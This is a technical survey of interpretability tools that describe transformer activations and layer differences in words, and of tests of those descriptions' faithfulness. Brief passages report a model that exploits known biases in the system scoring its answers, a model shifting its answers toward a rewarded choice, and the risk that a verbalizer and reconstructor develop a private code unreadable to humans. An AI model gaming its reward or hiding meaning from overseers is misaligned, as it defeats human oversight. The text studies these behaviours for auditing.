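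A difference between two descriptions can be meaningful when it comes from a deliberate edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation as the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice. They passed both texts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. These texts differed only in the edit, whereas two separately sampled descriptions differ in many irrelevant ways.

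### How well do the tools carry over to other layers?

The newsletter's author also gives a deeper reason for the failure. A layer-20 NLA can read layer 22 because the two layers represent most things in similar ways, but it wasn't trained to read whatever layer 22 represents differently. It would therefore miss the differences that the comparison was supposed to find.

This argument is persuasive for changes in how layers represent things, but it does not apply to every change in content. If layers 21 and 22 add "Mars" along a direction that layer 20 already uses for Mars, the NLA could well detect it.

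Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that an NLA can detect some differences between layers, including layers far from the one it was trained on. For six Taboo models, their NLA, trained on layer 24, revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they added a concept to the residual stream at layer 12, the concept also appeared more often in the NLA's output when its input came from layer 12 or 18.

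Such a difference is harder to interpret. If the concept is missing from the description at layer 24, the layers in between may have erased it, or they may have left it intact but added so much else that it was no longer among the most important things to mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clearer contrast by training separate NLAs at two depths of one misaligned model that exploited known biases in the system scoring its answers. The NLA just before the midpoint described the general idea of exploiting these biases, while the one at two thirds of the depth mentioned individual biases, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea. Earlier work with other methods had also found the general idea only at the earlier depth, which makes the contrast more credible than it would be from the two descriptions alone.

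Using an NLA on a fine-tuned model tests how well it handles activations further from those it was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that light fine-tuning usually caused little trouble. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The original NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had extensive further training on code. The researchers recommend measuring how far the activations have moved before reusing an NLA. The same measurement can be made between layers, but it is only a rough guide, since Gemma 3 27B's activations also moved a long way with little loss.

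Another option is to give the tool many layers at once. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads the activations after layers 8 to 35 together. It picked up concepts from early layers more often than the single-layer version, and did about as well or better on other tests. This NLA receives the input and output of every block in that range, but its reward depends only on reconstructing layer 24. Training therefore doesn't reward it for mentioning what changed between layers 12 and 20 unless that helps to reconstruct layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing also tried reconstructing five layers instead of one, which brought no clear benefit.

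### Translating layers into a common form

A verbalizer can also read unfamiliar layers through an adapter, a small network that converts their activations into a form it can use. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each model and layer, all connected to the same kind of verbalizer. Each adapter is trained first to help the verbalizer recover the original text, then to help it answer questions about that text. A verbalizer trained on Llama activations, with only a new adapter added for Qwen3-4B, scored slightly higher on word overlap than one trained on Qwen3-4B throughout (0.260 against 0.254).

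Two other projects connect adapters to an existing verbalizer. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates activations from several models into the form of layer-20 activations in Qwen2.5-7B, then uses that layer's published NLA unchanged. The cosine between the translated activations and their reconstructions was 0.820 to 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen's own activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes directions found by sparse networks, which are closer to Δ than whole activations are because each is only one part of an activation. Its adapters map directions from layer 7 of one model and layer 9 of another to a verbalizer for layer 16 of a much larger model. This improved the descriptions for the smaller of the two source models, but not for the larger.

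A single reader could describe both h_N and h_M if each had its own adapter, but the training in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tends to hide differences between them. Both activations come from the same text, so both adapters learn to help the reader recover the same words and give the same answers. If both adapters did this perfectly, the two descriptions would be identical, whatever the block had done.

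One could also translate both activations and then subtract. In the earlier example, a concept pointed along (1, 0) before the block and (0.6, 0.8) after it. An adapter that turned the second direction back into the first would make the difference zero, which is correct in that the block added no new concept. But the block did write the raw Δ, (−0.4, 0.8), to the activation. A description of the translated difference would therefore leave out any work the block did to put existing information into a form later layers can use.

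## What happens when a system is trained to describe the change across a stack of layers?

The verbalizers discussed so far learned mainly from whole activations, so a difference between two layers was unfamiliar input for them. In August 2026, Hao proposed training a verbalizer and a reconstructor on Δ, and called the result a natural language transcoder. The verbalizer receives only Δ and describes it in words. The reconstructor tries to rebuild Δ from the description alone.

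The first test used the largest possible block, all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The block's input, h_0, is the embedding of the current token, and its output, h_24, is the stream leaving the last layer. Hao expected that making general claims about a whole model would be easier than saying exactly what a few of its layers do. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were built from the same small model.

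### How the training works

Training began with a warm start, in which another language model, the teacher, wrote sample descriptions. For each example, the teacher received:

- the text up to the current token
- the top tokens when one applies the logit lens to h_0, and the top tokens for h_24
- the tokens whose logits rose or fell most between the two
- the change in entropy, which shows whether the probabilities became more concentrated or more spread out
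- the change in the gap between the top token and the runner-up.

Hao asked the teacher for two or three short bullet points covering what the transformer strengthened, what it suppressed (if the evidence supported this), what ambiguity it resolved, and what it prepared to do at the next token. The verbalizer learned to write these points from Δ, without the text or the token lists, and the reconstructor learned to produce Δ from the points.

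In the reinforcement learning phase that followed, the verbalizer wrote eight candidate descriptions of each Δ, and the reconstructor turned each one back into a vector. Each candidate's reward depended on how its reconstruction error compared with those of the other seven. If the average error in a group was 3, for example, a description with an error of 2 became more likely and one with an error of 4 became less likely. The reconstructor trained at the same time. Hao notes that this phase cannot work without the warm start, because an untrained reconstructor cannot turn text into a vector and so gives the verbalizer no useful signal.

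### Results on new examples

Hao tested the system on 5,000 examples that were not in the training data. The verbalizer always chose its most likely next token.

| Measure | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of Δ | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Mean squared error | 3.810 | 2.150 |
| Cosine between Δ and its reconstruction | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| KL divergence of the prediction | 5.571 | 2.221 |
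| Same top token as the model | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| Overlap of the top five tokens | 18.2% | 39.6% |

All six measures improved considerably, and the final descriptions account for about half the variance of Δ. The last three rows presumably come from adding the rebuilt Δ to h_0 and applying the unembedding. The resulting predictions are still poor, with the top token wrong in seven cases out of ten. With natural logarithms, the final KL divergence of 2.221 means that the reconstruction gives the model's likely next tokens about one ninth of the probability the model gives them, on a geometric average. After the warm start, it gave them about 1/260.

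The ordinary NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a higher FVE at both stages, but the figures are not directly comparable. Theirs come from much larger models and from activations scaled to a standard length. Hao scored the raw Δ, so a reconstruction of the wrong length also lowers Hao's FVE.

### A direction that all the changes share

After the warm start, the cosine was 0.667 although the FVE was 0.119. One explanation is that all the changes point partly in the same direction. Suppose the changes are (3, 4) on half of the texts and (3, −4) on the other half. Their average is (3, 0). Always guessing this average gives an FVE of 0 by definition, but its cosine with either change is 3/5 = 0.6. A reconstructor can therefore reach a fairly high cosine without learning anything about the individual text.

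The other explanation is that the reconstructions had the wrong length. If Δ is (3, 4) and the guess is (6, 8), the cosine is 1, but the squared error is 25, as bad as guessing zero.

Hao's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. A guess with a given cosine and the best possible length has a squared error of

|Δ|² × (1 − cos²).

If the reconstructions had nearly the best length, the average |Δ|² would be 3.810 / (1 − 0.667²) ≈ 6.9 based on the figures after the warm start, and 2.150 / (1 − 0.818²) ≈ 6.5 based on those after reinforcement learning. The test examples were the same, so the two averages should be equal. They are close, which makes large errors in length less likely.

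Dividing the error by one minus the FVE gives the variance of Δ, 3.810 / (1 − 0.119) ≈ 4.33. The rest of the mean squared length of Δ, between 2.2 and 2.5, is the squared length of the average change, roughly a third of the total. Always guessing the average change would then give a cosine of about 0.6. On this estimate, most of the cosine after the warm start came from the shared direction, while the later rise to 0.818 reflects information about individual texts. The estimate is approximate because it treats every example as having the average cosine. Scoring the average change as a baseline would show directly how much of the cosine comes from the shared direction.

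The shared direction matters more when the reward depends on direction alone. Blasi Núñez and colleagues write the usual NLA reward as −2(1 − cos), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for a perpendicular one. A constant guess with a cosine of 0.6 would already score −0.8. Subtracting the average change before training would remove this advantage.

### The audit of 100 descriptions

Hao also checked 100 descriptions to see whether the predicted next-token behaviour was plausible in context and whether each description was right about which tokens the model promoted and suppressed.

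| | Right about tokens | Wrong about tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible in context | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Not plausible | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Of the 100 descriptions, 48 passed each test, but only 20 passed both. If the tests were unrelated, about 23 would be expected to pass both (0.48 × 0.48 × 100), and the difference is well within chance for a sample of this size. The lack of a positive link is surprising. A verbalizer that read some changes well and others badly should pass both tests on the first kind and fail both on the second, which would put the overlap well above 23. Instead, 42% of the descriptions that were right about tokens were plausible, compared with 54% of those that were wrong.

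One of the errors Hao lists could explain part of this. The verbalizer sometimes described a token as promoted when its logit had fallen, because the token was among the model's final candidates. Such a description is plausible in context but gets the direction of the change wrong.

The audit can also pass descriptions too easily. A continuation can be plausible without being the one the model predicted, and some vague descriptions, such as a prediction that a noun comes next, would fit many texts. Pairing descriptions with the wrong texts and auditing those pairs would show how many pass by luck.

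The descriptions were best in four situations:

- The text allowed few reasonable continuations. In "ranks of 1A athletics", the description correctly had "ranks" shifting towards "of", and in a list of pizza sizes it had numbers shifting towards "inch".
- One section of a text was ending and another was beginning.
- The text had returned repeatedly to one narrow topic.
- The promoted tokens were related and suggested the same kind of continuation.

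Apart from the confusion between final candidates and changes, Hao found four kinds of weakness:

- The verbalizer often recognized that a date was coming but not which date. It had similar trouble with numbers, timestamps and unfinished words.
- It often identified the general subject but named the wrong person, place or subfield.
- Its descriptions were unstable on messy text, such as forum metadata, several pages joined together or a run of unrelated headlines.
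- It could not always tell which noun was coming, since different contexts can produce similar changes.

Like ordinary NLAs, the system is better at themes than at details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much individual claims matter by deleting them from NLA descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking single claims. If the same holds for Hao's system, a wrong detail reduces the verbalizer's reward only slightly, which would help explain how the FVE could quadruple while about half of the token claims were still wrong.

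### Is the change much different from the final activation?

Over the full stack, Δ = h_24 − h_0. If h_0 is much shorter than h_24, Δ is nearly equal to h_24, and the system is in effect an ordinary NLA for the last layer.

The available measurements strongly support this, although none covers the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports typical embedding lengths of about 0.8 to 1.1 in Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger related model. Hao's results give an indication of the length of Δ. If the mean squared error is averaged over the 896 coordinates, as is usual, a variance of 4.33 means that Δ typically lies √(4.33 × 896) ≈ 62 from its average, so its typical length must be at least about 62.

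With |h_0| = 1 and |Δ| = 62, the angle between Δ and h_24 cannot exceed about one degree. The two vectors would be practically the same. (If the error were instead a sum over coordinates, Δ could be as short as about 2, and the angle could be much larger.)

Growth in other models supports the first reading. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measured the length of the stream after the first and last layers, using short sentences about future events.

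| Model | After the first layer | After the last layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× |

These figures start after the first layer, so they leave out its effect on the embedding. But even fivefold growth would limit the angle between the change and the final vector to about 12 degrees.

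Hao's results therefore probably show how well a small model can describe its own last-layer activations. They provide little evidence about whether training on differences helps. The obvious control is an NLA trained on h_24 with the same teacher, data and number of steps. If it did equally well, the subtraction would have contributed nothing in this experiment.

### What the teacher's descriptions assume

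The teacher's instructions treat changes in token scores as the meaning of the computation. This is reasonable for a full stack because the model turns h_24 into token scores, but the comparison with h_0 is still odd.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-0.5B among the models that use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. The logit lens on h_0 therefore compares the current token's vector with every token's vector, including its own. The best match should usually be the current token, followed by similar tokens. This ranking is inferred rather than measured, and the final normalization's gains could change it.

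If the inference is right, the "suppressed" tokens would usually include the current token and closely related ones, whatever the text. Hao's example of "ranks" shifting towards "of" fits this pattern, since "ranks" is the current token and "of" is the next one. "Ranks" is at the top of the first list because the computation starts from its embedding, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model had "ranks" as a candidate for the next token and then suppressed it.

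The normalization creates another mismatch. The logit lens rescales h_0 to the same size as h_24, so h_0 has a large influence on the teacher's lists of increases and decreases, but it may account for only 1 or 2% of the length of Δ. Suppose the current token is "Monday". "Tuesday" might start with a logit of 19 because its embedding is similar, and end with 16, which is still high enough to make it the top candidate. The teacher's list shows a fall of 3. But the verbalizer receives a vector that is almost entirely h_24, in which "Tuesday" has a high logit, so it may well say that the token was promoted. This would produce the confusion between final predictions and changes that Hao observed.

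Token scores are a worse guide to what the layers are doing in a middle block. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) studied how three models process compound nouns by subtracting one logit-lens readout from another. At the noun itself, the resulting tokens were interpretable only in Phi-2, so a teacher working from the other two models' token lists would have had little to describe. Yet a trained probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation, showed that those two models had also done the computation.

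Reinforcement learning may not correct such a bias, because it starts from the teacher's style and rewards any text that helps the reconstructor. In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the format of the warm-start summaries persisted throughout training.

### A description of one change

Hao's system takes Δ as input and reconstructs it, so it is an autoencoder for changes. It is less like a sparse transcoder than the name "transcoder" suggests, because sparse transcoders predict a component's output from its input. Neither half of Hao's system receives h_N, and the training doesn't test whether the description would let anyone predict the output from the input.

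In the earlier example, one block doubles a number and another adds one. At an input of 1, both make the same change, so the verbalizer cannot describe them differently, and "the block added 1" would earn a perfect score for both. At an input of 3, "the block added 3" would earn a perfect score for the doubling block. A system could therefore reach an FVE of 1 on every text without ever stating that the block doubles its input.

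A reader could still look for the rule by collecting many descriptions alongside their inputs, as they could with raw values of Δ, but with less effort. The system does not do this step, and Hao's results do not measure it.

### What further experiments would test

A middle block would test whether the method can describe computation that is not yet a prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters shift sharply near the middle from mostly erasing features to mostly strengthening them, much as Llama 3.1 70B does. A block before the shift would test whether the verbalizer can describe what was removed. A block after it would be easier to describe, since a change that strengthens existing features resembles the activation it is added to.

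The same study suggests that the teacher would need evidence other than lists of tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the logit lens's top five tokens overlapped with the model's final top five by less than 30% until about 96% of the way through the layers, so lists from a middle block would have little to do with the final prediction. The teacher could instead receive active features or the results of experiments on the block.

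The block would also have to be short enough for Δ to differ from h_M. If the block's writes are perpendicular to its input, as they nearly are in Qwen2.5 models, then

cos(Δ, h_M) = √(1 − (|h_N| / |h_M|)²).

Spreading Qwen3-4B's 90-fold growth evenly over its layers gives these values:

| Length of the block | Growth of the stream | Cosine between Δ and h_M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 1.3× | 0.63 |
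| 4 layers | 1.7× | 0.80 |
| 8 layers | 2.8× | 0.93 |
| All layers after the first | 90× | 0.9999 |

Real growth is uneven and usually steepest near the end, so a block in the middle could probably be somewhat longer. The cosine is easy to measure before training, and a value close to 1 would be a warning that the system will mostly learn to describe h_M.

Hao next plans to build the verbalizer and the reconstructor from a larger model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the present one struggled with harder continuations. There is some evidence that the model's size is to blame. The model card *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18* describes an ordinary NLA for a model three times as large as Hao's, and this NLA also invents details. Given a question about the country containing Dallas, it described "country" as part of a discussion of Japan and Tokyo. At "Dallas", it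 mentioned a city where an event would take place but made no reference to the United States.

The most informative version of this experiment would change only the verbalizer and the reconstructor. If a 7-billion-parameter pair still could not identify the upcoming noun from the 0.5-billion-parameter model's Δ, the information would probably be missing from Δ or very hard to extract. If the model under study were also larger, better results could come from the more capable pair or from clearer activations. The FVE alone wouldn't settle the question either. Among the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests of informativeness.

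A practical advantage of matching the model under study to the reader is that training could start from the published NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, whose verbalizer is available as *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. It could then continue on blocks ending at that layer, much as Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training on differences between models.

Giving the reconstructor h_N as well as the text would test whether the description helps predict the output from the input. The score would need a blank-text baseline, because the reconstructor is a language model and might learn to imitate the block using h_N alone. If it reached an FVE of 0.60 with blank text and 0.65 with the description, the description would have removed only an eighth of the remaining error.

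This experiment makes sense only for a block that starts partway through the model. The input to the full stack, h_0, identifies the current token and contains nothing about the words before it, so it would add little. In a middle block, h_N would supply what the position already contained, so the text could mainly describe what the layers computed or brought in from other positions.

Even then, if the input were 3, the verbalizer could write "add 3" for the doubling block and the reconstructor would get the right answer. To reward "double it", training would have to use one description to predict the outputs for several different inputs.

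None of these experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work is the October study by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, which compared models rather than layers. Hao says training the larger version will take significant computing power and has asked readers for help.

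## How can a description of a block be tested for faithfulness?

A description can do fairly well on one test and badly on another, as Hao's did, so it matters which tests we weight most. From weakest to strongest, researchers can check whether a description sounds right to a reader, whether they can rebuild the vector from it, whether a surrogate based on it can run in the block's place, and whether it predicts what the block does after they change the input.

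| Test | What can pass without being faithful |
|---|---|
| Plausibility to a reader | A good guess from the text |
| Reconstruction error | False statements that still identify the vector |
| Substitution into the running model | A copy of the block, or a rule that works only on ordinary text |
| Prediction under intervention | A rule that fails on changes nobody has tried |

The ranking assumes equally thorough tests. Substitution on thousands of varied texts may well be better evidence than one successful intervention.

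### Descriptions that sound right or reconstruct well

A description's plausibility is weak evidence that it is faithful, because the reader usually compares the description with the text rather than with the block. "The block recalls Austin" sounds right whenever the next word should be the capital of Texas, even if other layers recalled it.

Reconstruction error at least depends on the vector, but a low error doesn't show that the description is true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the MATS research training programme, compared two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, Claude wrote the sample descriptions and was instructed to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. A language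 model later judged the NLAs' claims against the texts.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, although one of them wrote almost nothing true. This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the final token correctly, even when it invented the rest. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the final token still reached an FVE of 0.67.

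These NLAs were small and had little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often (64% of the time about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details), but its FVE is lower, at 0.61. Measuring FVE therefore can't replace checking the claims.

### Substitution and the choice of baseline

In a substitution test, a researcher runs the model with a surrogate in place of the block and measures the loss. Errors in directions that later layers ignore then cost nothing. The usual score has the same form as the faithfulness ratio of Arora and colleagues:

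score = (loss with the block ablated − loss with the surrogate) / (loss with the block ablated − original loss).

A score of 1 means the surrogate does as well as the block, and 0 means it does no better than ablation. The score therefore depends on what the researcher replaces the block with during ablation.

Suppose a block writes 9 on half of all texts and 11 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference from the correct value. A surrogate that always writes 10 ignores the text completely. Its loss is always 1, but its score can be almost anything:

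| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Score of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 0.99 |
| Average output, 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Output from a random text | 2 | 0.50 |

A zero baseline gives the surrogate credit for the constant part of the output, while the average baseline, like FVE, does not. The random baseline supplies the wrong value half of the time, which lowers the ablated model's performance more and makes the surrogate look better by comparison.

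*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which means taking the replacement from another text chosen at random. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that later layers don't need the information it carries about this particular text. Those layers may still depend on its output having a normal size and range. In the example, the value 10 never occurs, so real layers might respond to it unpredictably. A resampled output is always 9 or 11, so resampling removes only the output's connection to the text.

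The argument is a good one for testing whether information matters, but a misleading value is not obviously a fairer comparison than a neutral one for scoring a surrogate. Researchers can avoid the dispute by publishing the raw losses for several baselines. For a block, they should also ablate Δ rather than h_M, because setting h_M to zero would delete everything that earlier layers wrote, and almost any surrogate would beat that baseline.

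### A copy that explains nothing

Even a perfect score is uninformative if the surrogate is as complicated as the original. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) introduced certificates for surrogates of single layers, which Andric calls blocks. Each certificate records how far the surrogate's output differs from the layer's output on a set of prompts and how much the model's loss changes. It also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the check.

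When surrogates replaced all 22 layers of TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, the model's perplexity was 253.1618, within 0.00006 of the original. However, the surrogates contain the original weights, which Andric copied into a new format and ran with a different program. The small errors come from numerical differences between the two programs. The result shows that the new program works, but it doesn't explain what the layers do. Andric acknowledges that finding out what the weights mean still takes interpretive work.

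The copies also did about as well on new prompts as on those used for the certificates. This is usually a good sign in a surrogate, but a copy does this automatically. High fidelity supports an explanation only if the surrogate is much simpler than the block, or if it makes claims that could have turned out wrong. A fidelity score should therefore come with a measure of the surrogate's size, such as the number of active features or the length of the text.

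### How errors grow from layer to layer

Andric also proved a limit on the total error when surrogates replace many layers. Let ε_i be the largest error that the surrogate for layer i makes when it receives the correct input. Let L_i be the layer's stretch factor, the most by which the layer or its surrogate can multiply the distance between two inputs. An error made early passes through every later layer, so for layers 1 to n

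total error ≤ Σ_i ε_i × L_(i+1) × … × L_n.

With an error of 0.1 and a stretch factor of 1.5 in every layer, three layers give

0.1 × (1.5² + 1.5 + 1) = 0.475.

For 24 layers, the same sum is about 3,400. If the factor were 1, it would be only 2.4.

Andric checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, but the theorem requires limits that hold for every possible input. The measured errors come from ten short prompts with 251 tokens in all, so they don't establish such limits.

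The limits on the stretch factors also make the theorem's error bound far larger than the observed error. For five TinyLlama layers, the limits Andric could establish range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If these five layers were the whole model, the theorem would allow a total error of about 6 × 10¹⁸, whereas the largest error observed in the full 22-layer model was about 2.13.

Another of Andric's experiments gives a more realistic estimate of the growth. Reducing one MLP's output to a third changed that layer's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final vector by up to 42.23. This is a tenfold increase over the six remaining layers, or a factor of roughly 1.5 per layer.

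Replacing a block with one surrogate introduces one error instead of one per layer, so errors don't build up inside the block. But imitating 24 layers to within 0.1 is harder than imitating one layer that closely, and any layers after the block can still enlarge the error.

### Rewriting part of a model in words

A description in words can also take part in a substitution test, provided that something turns the words back into numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M:

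1. They trained a skip transcoder to imitate the MLP. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature.
3. Llama 3 8B read an explanation and a passage, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be at the passage's last token.
4. The transcoder's decoder turned the predicted activations into a replacement for the MLP's output.

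The transcoder alone, with its real activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia model trained on only a quarter of the data. With all activations predicted from explanations, the loss matched that of a model trained on 10–15% of the data, which was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. When Paulo and Belrose used predicted activations for only a random selection of features, the result was worse than setting those features to zero.

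They had already corrected the predictions so that each feature's predicted activations had roughly the same distribution as its real ones. Without this correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. When they matched the distribution exactly, the rewritten model did beat the zero baseline. They expected a larger calibration sample to work nearly as well, but the test already required 327 million predictions.

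The main problem was false positives. If Llama correctly recognized inactive features 99% of the time, it would still switch on about 330 wrong features, ten times the number that should be active. At 95%, which would look excellent in a sorting test, it would switch on about 1,600. The real rate was around 80%, which means about 6,500. The correction removed many of the false positives, but it also switched off features that should have been active. An explanation good enough for recognizing a feature's typical passages may therefore be much too vague to run a model on.

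Later work improved on parts of this. Goodfire's simulated activations repaired most of the damage from removing a neuron, but only for one neuron at a time. NLAs describe a whole vector at once, which avoids making thousands of separate predictions, and Hao's system does the same for Δ.

However, a verbalizer receives the vector that the reconstructor has to rebuild, whereas Llama had to predict the activations from only the passage and the explanations. Llama's task is closer to what a description of a net function should make possible. No one seems to have published a version of that experiment for a block of several layers.

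### Replacing Texas with California

Substitution on ordinary text can't distinguish rules that differ only on unusual inputs. An intervention creates such inputs deliberately. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing descriptions with interventions. It treats a description as a small program. An experimenter makes the same change to the program and the network, then checks whether they still agree.

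Suppose the description is "this block maps a state to its capital". If F is the block's net function, the description requires

capital read from F(h_N) = capital of (state read from h_N).

The equation should hold for ordinary inputs and for edited ones. To test it on the earlier example of Dallas, Texas and Austin, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and record h_N.
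2. Run it on the same sentence with "Oakland", and find the part of h_N that represents California.
3. Return to the Dallas sentence and replace the Texas part of h_N with the California part, leaving everything else alone.
4. Run the block and check whether h_M now favours "Sacramento".

A swap that leaves the answer as "Austin" is hard to interpret. The block may be mapping Dallas directly to Austin, or the researcher may have changed the wrong directions or missed a copy of "Texas" at another token position.

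The researcher should replace only the part of h_N that stands for the state. If the researcher replaced all of h_N at every position, the block would be processing the Oakland sentence, and the model would answer "Sacramento" no matter what rule the block used.

Blocks pose an additional difficulty because their input stays in the residual stream. The California part would still be in h_M, so the layers after the block could look up "Sacramento". To attribute the lookup to the block, one has to either show that Δ itself favours "Sacramento" or remove the California part after the block and check that the model still gives the new answer.

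In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a swap of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to find the groups of features for Texas and California. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

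They also suppressed groups of features without replacing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals in general made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

These results support the two-step explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside it, so the description "maps a state to its capital" would be accurate but incomplete. The swap also doesn't show which layers look up the capital, because the researchers judged it by the model's final answer and did not confine it to a fixed block of layers.

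### How often interventions succeed

The Dallas swap is one of several selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases they examined.

Of the interventions described earlier, the J-lens swaps succeeded 88% of the time, and the edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time. However, the two tests counted success differently.

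The rhyme edit may have worked simply because the new description contained the word "mouse" and the resulting vector promoted that word. Another experiment makes this less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 normally gives an odd number when a user requests one, but it almost always gave an even number when its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, converted the edit into a vector and added it at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed the model's representation of the reward, and its answers changed accordingly.

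All such tests require a researcher to know which part of the vector to change. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an article from Stanford's AI laboratory, points out that testing the wrong match between program and network can miss a structure that exists. Automated searches can suggest candidates, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits returned by one such method vary greatly with the search conditions. It recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the result is. The same precaution makes sense for any description of a block.

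### Causal scrubbing

Swapping Texas for California tests whether the block uses the state, but not whether it also uses something the description leaves out. Causal scrubbing tests for this by replacing everything the description treats as irrelevant. If the description is complete, performance should hardly change.

The method works backwards from the model's output. If a component matters according to the description, the method replaces its activation with one from another text that has the same relevant value. If the component doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any text. The method then does the same for the inputs of the components that matter, until it reaches the original text. It makes all these replacements in one run, and the researcher measures how much of its performance the model keeps.

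For the capital block, one could replace h_N from the Dallas sentence with h_N from a sentence about Houston. Both cities are in Texas, so the answer should remain "Austin". But a block that looked up the answer for each city separately would also pass, because Houston leads to "Austin" as well. A stricter test takes the state part from the Houston sentence and everything else from the Oakland sentence. If the block uses the city as well as the state, Oakland will make "Sacramento" more likely, and the score will fall.

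Redwood Research first tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. A score of 100% meant the loss was unchanged, and 0% meant it was as high as with randomly shuffled answers. A basic description of three attention heads scored 84% with one set of details about how some of them work, and 88% with another. With all the details, the score fell to 72%.

The results for induction were more surprising, because researchers had often presented this copying mechanism as a well-understood circuit. In a two-layer model, the standard description preserved only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% after the team expanded the description to include more routes by which information reaches the induction heads. For example, the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

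A higher score doesn't always mean a better description. The description "Everything in h_N matters" permits no replacements, so it scores 100%, but it explains as little as Andric's copied weights. Scores are comparable only between similarly detailed descriptions.

The method also can't show which of two features a block uses if they always occur together in the data. It can miss a component that normally suppresses the described mechanism, because ignoring that component may improve performance and hide other gaps in the description. It can only make replacements for which a suitable text exists.

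Members of the team later became more pessimistic. In the discussion of the post, Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris still considers the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but doubts that very faithful explanations are feasible for models beyond toy examples. The poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, according to Shlegeris, who recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another participant replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

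Practical tasks are a sensible way to choose tools, but they don't replace a test of faithfulness, because a tool can help an auditor find a problem even if most of its output is false.

### Hidden codes and guesses from context

Descriptions in words need two further controls. A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code in which, for instance, a semicolon stands for Texas. Reconstruction would then be good, but a human reader would not know what the semicolon meant.

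The usual control is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. Such changes reduced FVE only slightly for the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the loss didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but it also removed real information. The warm start seems to help prevent codes, because some early runs without it produced garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think codes would probably appear eventually if training optimized strongly enough for reconstruction.

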